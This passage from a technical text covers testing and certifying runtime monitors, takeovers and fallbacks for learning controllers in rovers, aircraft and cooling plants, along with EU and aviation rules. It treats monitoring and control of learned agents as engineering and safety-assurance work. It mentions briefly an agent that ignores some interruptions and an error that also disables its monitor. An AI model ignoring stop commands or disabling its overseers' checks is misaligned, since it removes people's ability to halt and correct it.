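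Requirements can also involve time. For the F-16 controller, airspeed had to stay within a set band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre, so the margin is the smallest gap between the airspeed and the edge of the band in those seconds. If the rover must also brake within 0.3 seconds of an alarm, its margin is 0.3 seconds minus the actual delay. A search can cover the rover's distance and braking requirements together by minimising the smaller of the two margins, but engineers should first put the margins on a common scale. Otherwise, the search will treat a comfortable margin of 0.1 seconds as more urgent than a distance margin of 0.9 metres.

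If a search for safety violations finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have tested the wrong scenarios. If it finds one, the cause can be extremely unlikely, such as five separate sensor faults in the same millisecond.

### Adaptive stress testing: searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely way to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, but the algorithm controls the surroundings instead of the rover. Its actions are disturbances such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as

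maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t)

subject to s_t being in E,

where s is the state of the simulation, a is a disturbance and E is the set of failures. Leaving out an optional term that speeds up training, the algorithm receives these rewards:

- 0 when the run reaches a failure.
- −α − βf(s) when time runs out without one. Here α is a large penalty and f(s) can measure how far the system was from failing.
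- log P(a) at every other step, which is more negative for less likely disturbances.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely failure. Suppose a rover hits a crate if its scanner misses the crate five times in a row, with a chance of 1 in 100 each time. The logarithms add up to −23. Suppose the rover can also hit the crate after a single missed scan (1 in 100) on a wet patch (1 in 50). Those logarithms add up to −8.5. AST gives the second failure the higher reward because it is more likely, and engineers should fix it first.

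One example in Koren and colleagues is a car approaching a crosswalk. The car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, and the algorithm controls both the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. The penalty for a run without a collision grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, which encourages the algorithm to bring them together early in training.

The best-known use of the method is in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and its results contributed to the case for certifying the system.

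Koren and colleagues point out that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall. They also describe the most likely failure as an upper bound on the likelihood of the others. This bound holds for each failure sequence individually, but the combined probability of the others can exceed it. If the most likely sequence has a probability of 1 in a million, 10,000 others that are each half as likely have a combined probability of 0.5%.

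Engineers need a further step to estimate the total. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use what the search has learned to make failures more common in simulation, then correct for having done so. The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the run's normal probability and q(x) its probability in the test. Suppose one run in 1,000 is normally on a slippery floor, and engineers raise this to one in two. Each slippery run then counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a normal one. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all on slippery floors, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure in 10,000 runs.

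The estimate is only as accurate as p. If slippery floors are really ten times as common as assumed, so are the failures. The estimate also omits any type of failure that the altered simulation never produces.

### Searching for a monitor's mistakes

To test the monitor, a search should look for runs in which the monitor is wrong, because a search for collisions mainly tests the agent. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does this with Baidu Apollo, a partly learned driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Its monitor estimates whether a collision will happen within a set number of seconds. The search favours runs in which that estimate was wrong and avoids runs similar to those it has already found. The monitor then trains on the new runs, and the search starts again.

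This search improved the monitor's F1 score on dangerous situations it had previously missed. With the same simulation budget, the improvement was up to 13.2 points larger than with random sampling or a search for collisions. Before this search, the monitor caught a larger share of dangerous frames than the best alternative, by 37.8 percentage points in one scenario and 29.8 in the other. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds.

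The false-alarm rate in this comparison was 5% of frames, which is high for a rule that brakes a car. At ten frames a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, although the alarms would probably come in clusters. The monitor also reads the driving software's messages, so it depends on the system it is checking. Once engineers have trained a monitor on the failures that a search found, they need new failures to test it.

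Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a learned controller with two possible filters. The controller keeps small delivery drones at least 100 metres apart by changing their speed. They calculated the most misleading satellite positions within a set limit, without needing a search, and gave these to the controller. At half the maximum strength, two drones 100 metres apart could appear to be 160 metres apart.

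Both filters first calculated the most dangerous positions consistent with the readings. One then used a barrier function to override unsafe commands, which made almost no difference to safety. The other passed these positions to the policy and used the command it produced, which reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%.

Zongo and Wei conclude that leaving decisions to a policy that has learned to be safe is better than overriding it with hand-designed rules. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because the filter that overrode the policy looked only one second ahead and could only slow down, hold speed or speed up. The policy was also frozen, and all the tests were in simulation. Still, the result is a good reason to test filters with misleading sensor data, because a mathematically sound filter can achieve almost nothing.

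### Real computers and simulated machines

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer runs its real software while another computer simulates the plant and supplies the sensor signals. Engineers can therefore cut power to the rover's computer repeatedly without damaging the rover. Jagtap and colleagues tested their pendulum controller this way.

These tests reveal faults that an ordinary simulation leaves out, such as missed deadlines, faulty drivers and slow restarts. When the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, a simulation in which the monitor responds instantly would underestimate the takeover distance by more than half.

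The physics is still simulated, so overheated brakes, dust on the scanner, a cable that comes loose when the rover shakes and electrical interference from the motors appear only if someone included them. Even well-understood physics can differ between the simulation and the real machine. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues fitted the same equations to a simulated model car and to the real one. The constant that determines how quickly the car's speed responds was 1.96 in simulation and 2.98 on the real car.

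Suppose the simulated and real cars both accelerate from rest towards 2 metres per second. After half a second, the simulated car is travelling at 1.25 metres per second and the real one at 1.55. A monitor tested only with the simulated car's constant would underestimate the real car's speed by about a fifth. Musau and colleagues avoided this by measuring the real car separately. Engineers should do the same, then repeat some of the simulated takeovers on the real machine to check whether the stopping distances agree.

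### How many takeovers are enough

If each takeover fails with probability p, the chance that n independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If all n succeed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/n, so 300 successes in a row give a bound of about 1%. If one takeover fails, reaching the same bound requires considerably more trials.

| Failures in the test | Takeovers needed to show a rate below 1% | Takeovers needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
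|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 63,000 |

If engineers fix the cause of a failure, they have a different system and should start counting again.

Whether a 1% failure chance is good enough depends on how often the monitor takes over. In a busy warehouse with two takeovers an hour, it means one failed takeover every 50 hours on average. A chance of 1 in 10,000 means one every 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous driving. Staging 30,000 takeovers at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, compared with 15,000 hours of waiting for them to happen in the warehouse.

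The takeovers also have to be independent. If engineers repeat the same approach ten times in each of 30 corridors, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the corridor, they have only about 30 independent tests. The bound then rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The test takeovers must also be representative. If 1% of takeovers happen on wet floors, a random set of 300 will include about three on wet floors. Even if all three succeed, the failure rate on wet floors could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). If these takeovers are the most likely to fail, they should be tested separately, with their own number of trials.

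Even at real-time speed, a simulator can run 30,000 five-second takeovers in about 42 hours. The resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to the real rover only if the simulator is accurate about failures that rare, which a few hundred physical tests cannot show.

### The limits of testing

Some machines must fail far less often than once every 5,000 hours. The usual target for passenger aircraft is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets a target like this.

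In their argument, a system has run for t hours without a failure, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test. The chance that it will run for another t hours without a failure is then 50%. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but very little evidence about the next billion. To support a claim about a billion hours, engineers would need to test for about that long, which is 114,000 years.

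Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good development methods and experience with similar systems, helps, but they did not think it could fill a gap of this size. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) cites an estimate that conventional methods could require hundreds of billions of hours of testing for autonomous control. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than a thousand years to fly 100 billion hours.

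A separate monitor lets engineers split the claim into smaller parts. Suppose they want to show that the rover has fewer than one uncaught error per million hours. If they tested the whole system, they would have to run it for 3 million hours without a failure. But if they already know that the agent makes at most one dangerous error per 100 hours, they only need to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 takeovers fail, which takes the 1,000 hours of staged tests.

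The shortcut works only if the agent's errors do not make takeovers more likely to fail. If 5% of errors also disable the monitor, the rover has an uncaught error about every 2,000 hours, however well the staged takeovers went. Staged tests can easily miss this because engineers trigger the takeovers themselves instead of waiting for whatever makes the real agent fail. The test plan includes sensor and software faults partly to find problems that cause both an agent error and a failed takeover.

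A learning agent also rarely keeps the same weights long enough to complete such tests. If it updates every night, each version drives for at most a day. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, warned that when an aircraft's neural networks learn in flight, the changes can be difficult or impossible to analyse with standard techniques.

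### What to test again after an update

Engineers do not have to repeat every test after each update. A result survives if it does not depend on how the agent behaves.

| Test result | After an update to the agent's weights |
|---|---|
| The fallback can stop the rover from anywhere in the recoverable region | Still valid if the rover and the floor are unchanged |
| The monitor blocks every command that leads out of the region | Still valid if the monitor treats the agent as a black box and still meets its deadlines |
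| Number of takeovers per hour | Measure again |
| Average failure rate per takeover | Measure again, unless the bound holds for every situation |
| Detector thresholds | Check on new runs and recalibrate if necessary |
| The restored checkpoint matches its record | Make a new record and repeat the drill |

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a safety filter whose guarantee still holds as the agent learns, because it relies on a proof that was completed before training and is unaffected by changes to the policy. In a simulated river crossing, agents never crashed during or after training. A version of the filter that could adapt to what the agent learned about its surroundings had an average reward of 4.2, compared with −5.0 for a version that could not. Both were equally safe, so counting crashes alone would have missed the difference in reward.

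The takeover rate needs to be measured again after each update, even if the guarantee still holds. If each takeover has a 1% chance of failing and an update raises the rate from two takeovers an hour to ten, a takeover will fail every 10 hours on average instead of every 50.

An update to the agent can also change the average failure rate, even if the monitor and the brakes stay the same. Suppose takeovers fail 0.1% of the time at low speed and 5% of the time at high speed. If a tenth of takeovers happen at high speed, the average is about 0.6%. If the updated agent drives faster and half of takeovers happen at high speed, the average is about 2.6%. Engineers who have a separate bound on the failure rate for each speed can calculate the new average from the log without staging the takeovers again.

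Some designs that appear to treat the policy as a black box still depend on it. The delivery-drone filter passes corrected positions to the policy and relies on it to respond sensibly. A policy update could change that response, so engineers would need to test the 90% reduction again. A larger policy network could also slow down a monitor running on the same processor, so engineers should repeat the timing tests after such a change.

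Searches for failures can reuse earlier work. Sitorus and colleagues trained an algorithm to steer simulated ships into the path of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They report that the algorithm remained effective against another version of that system and improved with further training. Engineers could likewise test each new version of a learning agent with an opponent trained against the previous version. The opponent would need some retraining, because one trained only against the old version may miss new weaknesses. The aviation study also extended AST to compare a system with a baseline, and engineers could use this to search for situations in which the new policy fails but the old one does not.

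For a rover that updates every night, the replay, the simulated takeovers and the hardware-in-the-loop tests can run automatically before morning. The physical tests depend more on the machine than on the policy, so engineers should repeat them on a regular schedule and whenever someone changes the brakes, tyres or scanner, even if the agent has learned nothing since the last test.

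## Experience in service and legal requirements

Staged tests show how a takeover works under conditions that engineers choose, but machines in service also meet conditions that nobody planned. Fighter aircraft, one experimental aircraft and Google's cooling plants have each used part of the design described so far, but only the cooling plants had a controller that kept learning from its own operation.

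### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. The pilot has the role that a learning agent has in other designs, and the monitor and fallback are conventional software. The system repeatedly simulates its own recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and compares the simulated path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

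An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up accelerates the aircraft upwards at about 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 234 metres to recover, 100 for the roll and 134 for the pull-up. A system that acted three seconds earlier would take control 300 metres higher, where a pilot flying low on purpose might still be planning to pull up.

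Pilots would probably switch off a system that often took over needlessly. Its developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system waits until the last moment to act, which keeps needless takeovers rare because a pilot who intends to pull up has usually done so by then. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the squadron that first tested the system went on testing fixes for problems found in the field.

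The magazine also describes a pilot from an allied nation who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and saved him. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between 2014 and about 2021. The total is probably higher now.

These rescues are strong evidence that a last-moment takeover can work outside a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence of how often it fails, because a list of rescues leaves out the crashes the system did not prevent. Even if the system had succeeded in all of ten emergencies, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. The monitor also has an advantage here that it would lack with many learning agents, because a pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect the flight computer, whereas a bad sensor can give false readings to both an agent and its monitor.

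Small civil aircraft now have a fallback that can land the aircraft. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the first time Garmin's system did this in a real emergency, near Denver. The system engaged automatically when the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious, but they let it land the aircraft because of cloud, mountains and ice. The monitor had detected a condition in which pilots often pass out, but it could not detect that these two were still conscious. Pilots may welcome even an unnecessary takeover if the fallback is good enough.

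### The X-62A test aircraft

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022, policies trained by machine learning began flying the aircraft in a programme run by the military research agency DARPA. In September 2023, such policies flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The Air Current describes the X-62A's monitor as a set of "safety trips" covering more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s and left the core system unchanged when they upgraded the computers for machine learning in 2022. The trips were therefore designed independently of any particular learned policy, as a Simplex monitor should be. Calspan's *X-62A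 Completes First Successful VSS Flight* also describes the aircraft's unmodified safety systems as the final safeguard.

Having an independent way to disengage the AI agent mattered for getting permission to fly. According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, high risk and a lack of independent control had previously kept machine learning out of such aircraft. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

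That is a good result for the policies, but it is not evidence that a takeover would have worked. The statement also covers only the pilots' switch, so we don't know whether the automatic trips acted. The Air Current adds that the AI had control only under tightly constrained conditions, which makes an uneventful record less surprising.

The policies learned between flights. Shield AI, one of the contractors, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that it trained agents partly by reinforcement learning and put them through a series of tests before they flew. DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This process closely resembles the staged release of new versions described earlier, with a very fast schedule and a human in the cockpit.

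Another project on the same aircraft comes closer to learning in operation. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a controller that combines machine learning with parameter identification, which estimates from flight data how the aircraft responds to its controls. Such a controller could adapt to damage that a frozen policy has never encountered. But the demonstration used an aircraft built to survive bad controllers, so it does not show that an ordinary aircraft could rely on an adaptive controller.

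### Cooling at Google

Google's data centres let a neural network control industrial equipment directly and improve with experience. Chris Gamble and Jim Gao of DeepMind and Google described the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). An earlier version had only recommended settings to human operators. The later one worked in a five-minute cycle:

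1. Thousands of sensors send a snapshot of the cooling plant to the AI in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect future energy use.
3. The AI discards actions about which it has low confidence, and those that break a list of limits set by the operators.
4. The local control system checks the chosen instructions against its own limits before it carries them out.

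The check in the fourth step does not depend on the cloud software, so an error in that software will not necessarily reach the pumps and chillers. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the local system then returns to the conventional rules that ran the plant before. This fallback is unusually credible because those rules have already been used for years in the same building.

Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew as the AI gathered data, from 12% of the energy used for cooling at launch to about 30% nine months later. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities.

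These results support the claim that a learning controller can do useful work inside fixed limits. They are weaker evidence about safety, because energy savings do not show how often the local system rejected an instruction or whether every return to conventional control went smoothly. Cooling also allows more time to correct errors than flight does. If a bad setting warms a hall by 0.2 degrees a minute, the temperature rises by one degree in the five minutes before the next decision, whereas the diving F-16 descends 100 metres every second.

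### Whether the record supports the designs

Evidence from service is stronger for the monitor and the fallback than for the rest of the recovery. Auto GCAS has rescued pilots, and for more than two decades the X-62A's trips have protected the aircraft while it flew with experimental controllers. But neither record includes an agent whose weights changed while it was in control. The cooling system did learn from operation, but its plant was slow enough for people to intervene.

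None of the three accounts reports the whole sequence after a bad update, in which a monitor stops the machine, engineers restore an earlier policy and the agent safely resumes learning. The fatal Uber crash and the Cruise collision also show that a safeguard can be present but lack the authority to act, or can do harm after a wrong diagnosis. A fair test would record every time a takeover was needed, including when it came too late or did not happen.

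Robot makers have mostly avoided the problem by freezing their policies. Where humanoids do change after deployment, a survey by Nguyen and colleagues finds a shift from changing the main weights to using small, reversible modules. This makes rollback easier because engineers can remove a module and leave the original policy intact. However, the survey also finds that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability.

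### Which requirements are binding

A manufacturer has to obey a law but can usually choose whether to follow a standard. In the European Union, if the European Commission lists a standard as "harmonised" with a law, a product that follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Guidance explains how an authority reads the rules but cannot add new ones.

| Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
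|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law | Adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends it | Binding law | In force since 27 July 2026, with new AI requirements for machines due by 2 August 2028 |
| ASTM F3269, on aircraft | Voluntary standard | First published in 2017, revised in 2021 |
| ISO 10218, on industrial robots | Voluntary standard | Revised in 2025 |
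| Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation | Guidance | Four chapters released, the AI chapter not yet agreed |
| EASA and FAA papers on machine learning | Guidance and plans | Neither offers a general route to approval for learning in flight |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines such as factory robots and warehouse vehicles, but not aircraft, ships, trains or cars that need type approval for the road. The original start date was 14 January 2027, but a correction moved it to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The July 2026 amendment did not change that date, and a Northern Ireland Assembly memo about the amendment also gives 20 January.

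Under the strictest procedure, an outside inspection organisation, called a notified body, must assess two categories of learned equipment. These are safety components that use machine learning for "ensuring safety functions" and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving", and machinery with such systems built in. Officials confirmed the assessment requirement in the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

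A learned failure detector that decides when the rover brakes performs a safety function, so the words "ensuring safety functions" probably bring it under this assessment. If the learning agent only chooses routes and speeds, while a fixed monitor does the braking, the agent probably falls into neither category. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep the learned part out of the safety function, as Simplex does.

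The agent would still have to meet other requirements. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy, the control system must:

- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
- allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by safety software, which the manufacturer must keep for a year
- allow people to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

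A safety filter or a takeover rule can enforce the first requirement. The third requirement could include restoring an earlier checkpoint, but the text does not define "correct", and loading old weights would not by itself stop a moving machine.

Some rules that apply to all control systems affect learning even more directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". Under this rule, it would be hard to defend a takeover threshold that training adjusts to raise the agent's reward, as in the blending system AutoSafe. Automatic recalibration of a failure detector could be hard to defend for the same reason. In both cases, the manufacturer would have to show that no permitted change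 could create a hazard.

Under the regulation, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The theory of safely interruptible agents required an agent to ignore some interruptions so that it could keep exploring. Ignoring stop commands on a real machine would break the rule. The regulation also requires that a piece held by a machine not fall, so a fallback that opens the gripper is unsuitable for an arm holding a glass in the air.

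Before selling a machine that learns, manufacturers have to assess the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of its behaviour. Anyone who later modifies the machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan has to assess it again if the change creates a hazard that requires significant new protection. Planned learning within tested limits should therefore be easier to justify than an improvised update. The machine also has to collect evidence of changes to its software, and the log of safety-software versions has to remain available for five years. A rollback changes installed software too, so it would make sense to log each restore and the reason for it.

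### What counts as self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the phrase covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment or also those that learn during training and then stay fixed. Almost any safety function based on a trained neural network would need assessment by a notified body under the broader reading, whereas the narrower one could allow a manufacturer to avoid the strictest procedure by freezing the weights.

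The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving", since a frozen network does not change in use. But a frozen safety network can also fail in ways that are hard to predict, which is a reason to inspect it too. The choice of reading affects far more products than the few that learn in operation.

The European Commission's guidance on AI-based safety functions in machinery is unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guidance on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as vibration and protection against software corruption. The chapter on AI-based safety functions had not yet received full approval from its editors. Courts would not be bound by the guidance even once it is finished.

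Industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the two categories for self-evolving systems until at least 24 months after it finishes its guidance on them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this. The associations have a point, because a manufacturer can hardly prepare for an inspection without knowing whether its product needs one. But a delay tied to unfinished guidance would have no fixed end, and workers would work alongside these machines in factories in the meantime. The July amendment did not grant the delay.

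### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation. Its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems and include data quality, documentation and human oversight. For machines, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for these systems exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

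Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves machines without equivalent AI-specific duties. This is true for subjects such as data governance and bias. But the gap is smaller than it sounds, because the Machinery Regulation already restricts what a self-evolving control system may do, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. The greater risk is that the Commission finishes the new requirements late or makes them weaker than the ones they replace.

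The amended definitions also affect which agents the new requirements will cover. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for purposes such as optimising performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that saves the rover's battery is therefore not a safety component, but one that steers it among people probably is. A safety component is high-risk only if its product also needs an assessment by an outside body. A learning rover with a conventional monitor may not need one, so its agent could be dangerous enough to count as a safety component without being subject to the high-risk rules.

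### Aircraft that learn

Neural networks are particularly hard to certify for use in aircraft. Cofer explains that the software guideline DO-178C requires developers to show that a program implements its requirements and does nothing else. Developers normally do this by tracing code back to the requirements, but they can't tell from a network's source code why it responds to an image in a certain way. Run-time assurance shifts much of the burden of certification to the monitor, which developers can check by ordinary methods.

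ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard for this approach. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", a term that includes learned components. The 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. In 2020, Cofer described an ambitious goal for the standard, to make the monitors good enough that the FAA, the US aviation authority, would let a complex function evolve without recertifying the aircraft. That would suit a learning agent, but following the standard does not give an operator permission to update a policy in flight.

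The FAA's position is more cautious. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and sets out a plan to introduce AI step by step. Europe's EASA limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models trained before operation, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. An airline that wants a system to learn today has the best chance of approval if it collects data in flight, trains a new version on the ground and submits that version.

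The 2026 amendment also affects European aviation law, but less directly than machinery law. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. This duty creates no immediate obligation for aircraft manufacturers and leaves the existing certification authorities in place.

### Industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation around it, including tools and fences. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition and incorporates material on robots that share a workspace with people. It also adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an intrusion could affect safety.

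The standard fits a learning robot arm best if conventional safety functions, such as a speed limit and a protective stop, keep working whatever the policy commands. It contains no general method for showing that a policy is still safe after an update. Following the standard may also not be enough to comply with the new EU law. At the April 2026 meeting, the Commission said it would restrict the legal effect of existing harmonised standards where necessary, especially for new requirements such as those on AI safety.

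ISO 10218 does not cover every robot in this field. If the rover carried loads in a warehouse, it would more likely come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Humanoids need a different standard because a protective stop that cuts the power can make them fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, was still in development in 2025.
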